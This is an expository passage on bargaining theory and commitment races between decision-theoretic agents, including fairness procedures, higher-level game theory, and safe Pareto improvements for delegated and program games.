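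Two players may also use different bargaining theories. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each player should receive the same fraction of the highest utility she could get. This agrees with Nash's solution when both players value money in the same way. But suppose Bob's utility is the square root of his dollars, which makes him averse to risk. Nash's solution then maximises x√(10 − x) and gives Alice $6.67. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule sets x/10 equal to √((10 − x)/10) and gives her $6.18. If Alice's program follows Nash and Bob's follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, they demand $6.67 and $3.82. These demands add up to $10.49, so both players get nothing.

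Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way for players with different ideas of fairness to avoid this. Each player lists outcomes she would accept, starting with the one she considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for her and slightly worse for the other player. Suppose Alice and Bob are splitting ten dollars. Alice thinks five dollars each is fair, while Bob thinks he should get six and Alice four. For each dollar one player gives up from their own fair share, they reduce the other's share by ten cents. Their lists meet where Alice gets about $3.89 and Bob gets about $4.89. They waste about $1.22, but both do better than with no agreement. Bob gets less than the five dollars he would have had by accepting Alice's idea of fairness, so he gains nothing by exaggerating his claim.

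*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* accepts these advantages if both players join the procedure, but questions whether they would. Suppose Bob is confident that Alice will back down rather than risk getting nothing. If he joins, she no longer has to fear the worst outcome and may claim more, so he stays out. Alice could promise not to claim more than she otherwise would have, but she would then have to prove what she would have done in a situation that never arose.

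### Racing to commit

A player can try to avoid bargaining by committing to a demand before the other player does. A UDT agent is well placed to do this, because it chooses its policy without waiting to see what others do.

Demski describes a meeting between two such agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to announce its policy first, so that the other has to respond to it. But each also wants to know how the other would respond to every policy it might choose. Finding this out takes time, so an agent has to learn less to commit sooner.

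A policy is also harder to choose than a single action, because it has to cover more possibilities. But an agent that wants others to take its policy into account has to choose it quickly, using a simple and predictable method. Demski thinks two agents that choose policies early face the same coordination problem as two that choose actions late.

A delay between making a commitment and proving it to the other player can be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose Alice and Bob can each lock in a demand for six dollars, but each needs a minute to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands during that minute, they find out too late that their demands total twelve dollars.

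*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* agrees that a well-designed updateless agent could avoid such commitments when they are thoughtless, for example when they overlook a compromise it would have liked. But if two agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, daring is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability above 2/3. If each driver puts that probability at 0.7, both maximise expected utility by daring, and they crash, even though each knew that a crash would be the worst result for both.

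### Choosing a procedure is another game

When players can commit early, they have to choose policies instead of actions. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* describes the levels of strategy that result. At the lowest level, a player simply acts. At the next, she reacts to the other player's action. One level up, she knows how he reacts and chooses an action to exploit it. For example, a driver might throw her steering wheel out of the window because she knows the other driver will see it and swerve. Above that, she chooses how to react so as to influence an opponent who plans this way. She might adopt a policy of ignoring threats, for example, so that he has no reason to make any.

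If one player is exactly one level above the other, their choices eventually lead to a definite pair of actions. If they are on the same level, nothing determines who responds to whom. A player could try to find out her opponent's level and go one higher, but if both players do this, they never finish. The post also mentions the metathreat hierarchy, in which players on the same level repeatedly respond to each other at random and the long-run frequencies determine what they do on the level below. This treats the players as equals, but little is known about what it recommends.

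A proposal on LessWrong treats the choice of procedure as a game. In this *Meta-Game*, each *Meta-Player* chooses a decision theory. Someone then picks an ordinary game at random and assigns each position in it to a decision theory drawn at random from those the Meta-Players chose. The results count as the Meta-Players' payoffs. The Meta-Game is meant as a benchmark for decision theories. A good one should produce good results when everyone uses it, and others should not be able to exploit it.

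With only one Meta-Player, the players in every position use the same decision theory, so the benchmark measures how well a theory does if everyone adopts it. The Meta-Player then faces an ordinary decision problem, as in Slepnev's games with a shared utility function. But solving it requires adding up payoffs from different positions, and therefore comparing different players' utilities.

With more than one Meta-Player, the regress returns. Suppose the only game is the division of ten dollars, and chance decides who is Row and who is Column. One decision theory always demands five. Another demands seven as Row and three as Column. When they meet, they get something only if the second theory is Column, in which case the demands are five and three. The average payoffs are:

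| | Always five | Seven as Row, three as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 5, 5 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Seven as Row, three as Column | 1.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

This is a coordination game with two pure equilibria. Each theory averages 5 when everyone uses it, so comparing them under universal adoption doesn't show which is better. "Always five" does better only if more than 5/12 of the opponents also use it. Before the Meta-Players can choose a decision theory, they need to know which one the others are likely to choose, and they lacked this knowledge in the original game.

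The proposal suggests that Meta-Players in the same position will probably choose alike and should take this into account. But it treats the correlation between their choices as an empirical matter that depends on how the players came to be as they are. Even a perfect correlation leaves the tie in the table, although it ensures that the players break the tie the same way. The benchmark stops the regress by assuming an answer to the question that started it. It gives a definite ranking once we specify the games and the other Meta-Players, much as decision theory ranks acts once we specify the probabilities.

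### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on an equilibrium may still be able to make their disagreement less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for what they call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as in the original, however they would have played it.

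In the main example, two countries want the same desert. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

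Going without an army is strictly dominated, so both countries arm. The remaining game resembles Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, and neither can assign probabilities to what the representatives will do.

The countries can instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of demands as though it were worth −3 to each side. To the representatives, the new game looks just like the old one with armies, so they demand the desert whenever they would have before. But when both demand it without armies, the countries actually get 1 each instead of −3. Every other result is the same as before. The countries therefore avoid the harm of war without deciding who should get the desert.

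The argument assumes that the representatives never play strictly dominated strategies, and that removing such strategies doesn't affect how they play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the strategies and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must be binding and must apply only if the other country gives matching ones, since otherwise an armed country could invade an unarmed one. Programs that read each other can meet this last condition.

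The assumption about similar games is the easiest to doubt. A representative who cared about her country's real interests would know that a clash without armies does no harm, so she might demand the desert more often. Her country would have to give her a reason to fear the clash as if it were a war, such as a bonus that depends on the artificial payoffs.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) considered players who do have probabilities for what others will do. Each player submits a program that contains a default program and a renegotiation rule. The submitted programs work out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both rules give the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

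In one of their examples, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Row and 1 to Column, the second is worth 1 to Row and 3 to Column, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody gets anything. This would happen if each insisted on its own user's favourite, but if both can renegotiate, they can fall back on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well in expectation by using some renegotiating program, provided she is certain that others won't punish her for it. Roughly, a program that doesn't end up renegotiating with hers must treat her program as it would have treated her default. This assumption is substantial because it excludes an opponent who demands more from her once he sees that she can avoid the worst outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that players would have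 little reason to treat a program differently if it behaves the same towards them.

The players still have to choose among improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by having each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that is efficient, meaning that no other outcome there is better for both players. Under similar assumptions about punishment, they prove that each player has a program that she likes at least as well as any other and that guarantees her the least she would get in any efficient outcome of the game. Agreeing to this minimum doesn't weaken her position, because any efficient deal she could have won by holding out would also give the other player at least his own minimum.

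The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the scheduling example, it gives each player 1 instead of nothing. In Chicken, the worst efficient outcome for a driver gives 2, so two stubborn drivers would each get at least 2 instead of crashing. But in the division of ten dollars, one efficient outcome gives all the money to Row and another gives it all to Column, so each player's guaranteed minimum is zero. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee is possible in general under their assumptions.

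More recent work gives the players new ways to change the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, introduced token games, in which the players choose meaningless symbols after committing to act in the original game according to the symbols chosen. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) also lets them pay each other. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. He would never concede in the original game, but the drivers can use this option, together with payments, to build a token game in which every payoff is halfway between its original value and 5. A crash then gives each driver −2, and swerving while the other dares gives 3 instead of 1. The strategic situation is otherwise the same, so they should play as they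 would have played before.

Payments between the players can't improve the division of ten dollars in this way. Every exact division already uses all the money, so a change that made nobody worse off would have to leave those payoffs unchanged. The only other changes allowed are to the scale of each player's payoffs, and a change of scale that doesn't alter two different payoffs doesn't alter any of them.

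Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore bring in an outside bettor. Under their scheme, the players write down their demands as usual but agree to collect the full ten dollars whatever they write. Each keeps what the original rules would have given them, and the bettor, who has paid them in advance, gets anything left over. If the demands clash, the players still keep none of the ten dollars, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid a clash. If the bettor thinks they will clash one time in five and otherwise divide the money exactly, he should be willing to pay up to two dollars.

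The sale must not affect how the players play. They must make no other commitments beforehand, the bettor must have no influence over them, and they must not learn anything about each other from the price. To prevent that, someone else can keep the price secret until the game is over. Under mild assumptions about the bettor's beliefs, such an improvement exists for almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

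Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine strategies per player. Token games with payments produced improvements far more often than earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they allow one player to take more of the gain at the other's expense. The same difficulty arises with the bettor's two dollars. The scheme gives each player one dollar, but if they could agree on how to divide two dollars, it is unclear why they could not have agreed on how to divide ten.
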